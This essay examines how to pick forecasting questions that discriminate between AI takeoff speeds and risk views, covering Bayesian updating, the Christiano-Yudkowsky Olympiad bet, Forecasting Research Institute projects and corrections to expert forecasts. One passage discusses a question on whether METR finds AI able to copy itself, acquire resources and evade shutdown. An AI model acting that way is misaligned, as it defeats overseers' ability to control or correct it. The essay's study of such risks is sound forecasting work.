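Nobody will know how fast takeoff is until it happens, but some earlier events are more likely before a fast takeoff than before a slow one. A question about such an event can serve as an indicator of speed, but it is useful only if people who expect different speeds give it different probabilities. If AI revenue were just as likely to double next year before a slow takeoff as before a fast one, its doubling would not be evidence for either.

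### Updating on an indicator

Suppose a forecaster gives slow takeoff a 30% chance, moderate 50% and fast 20%. Her indicator is whether the doubling time of METR's time horizon halves by the end of 2028 and stays halved for a year. She thinks this has a 10% chance of happening if takeoff is going to be slow, 30% if moderate and 70% if fast. When she learns the answer, she should update the probability of each speed:

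new probability = old probability × chance of that answer at that speed / overall chance of that answer

The overall chance of a yes is 0.3 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%, or 32%.

| | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After a yes | 9% | 47% | 44% |
| After a no | 40% | 51% | 9% |

A yes would more than double her probability of a fast takeoff, and a no would more than halve it. Either answer would hardly change her probability of a moderate takeoff, because she thought a yes was about as likely in a moderate takeoff as it was overall. She would need a different question to tell a moderate takeoff from the other two.

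The two possible updates have to balance, because if she expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. She has a 32% chance of raising her estimate of fast takeoff to 44% and a 68% chance of lowering it to 9%, which averages to the 20% she started with.

Even this indicator would leave her with most of her uncertainty. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is zero when one speed is certain and highest when all three are equally likely. On average, learning the answer would reduce her entropy by about 10%. Her figures of 10%, 30% and 70% are also guesses, since nobody has observed a takeoff of any speed. If the 70% should be 50%, a yes should raise her probability of fast takeoff to only 36%.

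More questions help if they are different enough. Suppose a second indicator has the same three probabilities and also gets a yes. If the two indicators are independent at any given speed, her probability of a fast takeoff rises to 67%. But if one new model settles both questions, so that the second yes always comes with the first, she should stay at 44%. The set should also include questions where a yes makes slow takeoff more likely, such as whether AI will add a lot to economic output while people still do most AI research.

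### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term question that would separate their views. Yudkowsky named several events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect training runs that large until after the main dangers of AI had passed. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

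Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement they could bet on: whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

In July 2025, two companies reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement that its model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A betting market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

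The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a 67% chance of being the better one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have given Christiano's view only a 52% chance.

Both men thought gold unlikely, so the answer would probably be no, which would provide almost no evidence for either view. For someone who trusted them equally, the bet would on average have removed only about 1% of the uncertainty about whose view was better. If Christiano had instead given 40% to some other event and Yudkowsky 80%, a yes would still have favoured Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, but a no would have favoured Christiano by 3 to 1, and the question would have removed about 12% of the uncertainty on average. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred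 a question on which he was closer to 50%. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his views on takeoff. His probability of a "hard" (fast) takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, the takeoff figures imply that he thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if not. They also imply that his 30% should have fallen only to about 28% if there was no gold.

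That is a large update from a single mathematics contest, and Christiano gave several reasons for caution. He had never worked on theorem proving, the field had almost no trend to extrapolate, and investment in it had been low. The result was therefore weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. He had originally written that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight. When a commenter objected that this was far too strong and suggested something like 1.05 times, Christiano moved the rule to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much. The bet tested the two men's quick guesses more than their theories, because each had thought about the question for only a few hours.

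How an event happens can matter as much as whether it happens. Commenters warned in 2022 that a program built for certain types of problem might win gold in an easy year without coming close to solving the hardest problem. In 2025, Willison noted in a blog post that both models had scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth under his rules. But OpenAI's model was a general language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, which is more impressive than the specialized program the commenters had in mind.

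The bet had weaknesses, but both men recorded their probabilities beforehand. In another of their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky suggested that the program EfficientZero, which reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view if the report was true. They had not both made forecasts before that result, so nobody can say how strongly it favoured either side.

### Twenty-two people look for a better question

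The Forecasting Research Institute searched for such questions on a much larger scale in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The aim was to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The project was about risk rather than takeoff speed, but it shows how hard it is to find informative questions.

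Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for longer forecasts on four.

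The two groups came to understand each other's arguments well but barely changed their forecasts. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, a reason unrelated to the debate.

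Rosenberg and colleagues rated each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that the answer would remove on average. The Olympiad bet scores about 1% on this measure. The question that scored highest for each participant would remove about 5% of the uncertainty for the median worried participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The report works through one pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

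| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that METR would find dangerous abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, which the report combines into 22%. At those odds, the expected gap between them is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. The expected gap shrinks mainly because Yael would worry less if METR found nothing, although a finding of dangerous abilities would widen it.

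One of the project's questions was close to a test for fast takeoff. It asked whether the computing power needed to match the best score on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month by 2030. Participants tended to see such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself. The median worried participant gave it a 15% chance and the median sceptic 2%, but learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair by only 1.4%.

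Economic questions did badly for a different reason. Whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group, partly because 4% wouldn't be very surprising. Growth above 15% in a year before 2070 would matter more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Both kinds of growth could still be good indicators of takeoff speed, even if they don't show whether a fast or slow takeoff would end badly.

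Many participants would change their estimates most if they learned that people like themselves had changed their minds. If several leading AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but most sceptics wouldn't change theirs at all. This question is expected to increase the disagreement between a typical pair by about 10%.

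The questions had limited room to change minds from the start. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. The same 10% limit applies to someone who gives fast takeoff a 2% chance ever reaching 20%. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could remove much of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises the deeper difficulty that people often disagree because they see the world differently. A list of events that one side considers important may then leave out what the other side cares about.

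Participants also never said how they would update if several surprising events happened together, so the project can't show how much a whole set of questions would achieve.

### Conditional trees

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each began with a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially and estimated by how much. These estimates form a tree in which each branch shows the risk after some event has happened. Events had to be at least 10% likely, though sometimes only if an earlier event in the tree had happened.

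The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. They compared 13 of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed on average |
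|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Best question from the forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Machines match human intelligence (forecasting sites) | 0.14% |

The ninefold difference is between small numbers, and even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty. The ratings came from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about extinction, who had to make difficult forecasts very quickly. Still, the comparison suggests popularity is a poor guide to which questions are informative. The method also takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each.

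Nobody seems to have used the method on takeoff speed. The closest attempt is a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. They described four scenarios for 2030 that differed partly in takeoff speed, and about 20 experts and forecasters listed and ranked developments that would lead towards each one. Only five or six people forecast a typical question, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. To use such a list to update their views on takeoff speed, forecasters would also have to estimate how likely each development is at each speed.

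### Shifting forecasts upward

Experts have often underestimated AI progress, so someone who wants to use their forecasts before any of these questions resolve might first make the obvious correction and raise them.

The contests already described allow a small test. On the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 results were on average 0.58 higher in log-odds than the forecasts. A reader who had learned from this could have multiplied the odds in later forecasts by 1.8. MATH and MMLU alone suggest a larger correction of 3.3. The table applies both to the median forecasts that AI Digest collected for the end of 2025:

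| Benchmark | Forecast | Odds × 1.8 | Odds × 3.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 69% | 40.7% |
| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 84% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 83% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Average error in points | 10.1 | 8.4 | 14.0 | |

The smaller correction improves two of the four forecasts and worsens the other two, with a slight gain on average. The larger one does worse than no correction, although it comes from the more relevant benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the smaller correction would have improved the median forecast of respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3, raising it from 11% to 18%, but worsened the median of those who answered afterwards, raising it from 51% to 65%.

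The same problem affects probabilities of jumps. Suppose organisers triple the forecast odds of every jump, which turns 10% into 25%. This improves the Brier score if jumps originally forecast at 10% happen more than 17.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and worsens it if they happen less often.

Now suppose the true figure is 25%, so the organisers' correction of the experts' original 10% is exactly right. If the experts notice their past errors and start saying 25% themselves, the organisers' rule turns that into 50%. The expected penalty for this error is 0.0625, nearly three times the 0.0225 for leaving the original 10% uncorrected.

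### Adding a trend or trusting better forecasters

Averaging expert forecasts with an extended trend is a more cautious correction. It works well when the two err in opposite directions. For example, if experts forecast a score of 40%, the trend gives 70% and the actual score is 60%, the average of 55% is closer than either. In the XPT, group medians did not beat the trend baseline, so giving the trend some weight is reasonable.

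It is harder to decide how much weight to give the trend. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's experts expected a FrontierMath score of 31% by December, while the only trend then available, extended in log-odds, gave about 92%. The actual score was 40%. Averaging the two forecasts equally in log-odds gives roughly 70%, which is much further off than the experts were. Giving the trend a tenth of the weight gives 38%, close to the actual score, but nobody had a reason to choose that weight in advance.

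A blend also can't help when both forecasts underestimate progress, because it lies between them. This happened with onshore wind, whose costs fell faster than either the experts or the long-term trend suggested. For sudden jumps, adding a trend may even make the underestimate worse. A trend line contains no jumps, and the historical rate of very large ones is around 1%. If the true chance is 20% and an expert says 10%, averaging the expert's forecast with that 1% gives 5.5%, which is further from the truth.

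The remaining option is to give more weight to people who have forecast well. The rule Christiano first proposed for the Olympiad bet multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a new event a 40% chance and Christiano gives it 10%. The combined forecast is 25% with equal weights and 30% with the 2-to-1 weights in Yudkowsky's favor from the bet.

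In a larger example from the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. If the four AI results count as one surprise that favours the experts by 3 to 1, the combined forecast rises to 7%. If the results are independent and favour the experts by 65 to 1, it rises to 8.9%. The dispute over whether they were independent therefore affects this forecast by only about 2 percentage points.

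Weighting forecasters by their scores on one kind of question can make the combined forecast less accurate on another kind, though. Experts predicted that robotaxis would account for 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, and superforecasters predicted 2%. Giving the experts three times as much weight raises the combined forecast from 4.5% to 5.8%, but the superforecasters have looked closer to the truth so far. Some people in the AI Digest survey and the XPT also scored well because they answered late or had inside news, and those advantages may not carry over to the next question.

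### The case for leaving forecasts alone

There are too few independent results to show which correction will work next time, and forecasters keep learning from the same results. They may also adapt to the correction. If people know that the organisers will triple their odds, someone who believes 25% can answer 10%, which the correction will turn into 25%, and the published record would then no longer show what people believed.

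Organisers can avoid much of this by publishing the original forecasts, fixing any correction formula before the questions resolve, and scoring the original and corrected forecasts on the same questions. For example, the institute could apply the 1.8-fold correction to all of LEAP's benchmark forecasts for 2027 and compare the errors when the results come in. Until a correction has beaten the original forecasts several times, on events that don't all depend on the same few models, the original probability with a wider range around it is probably the safer choice.
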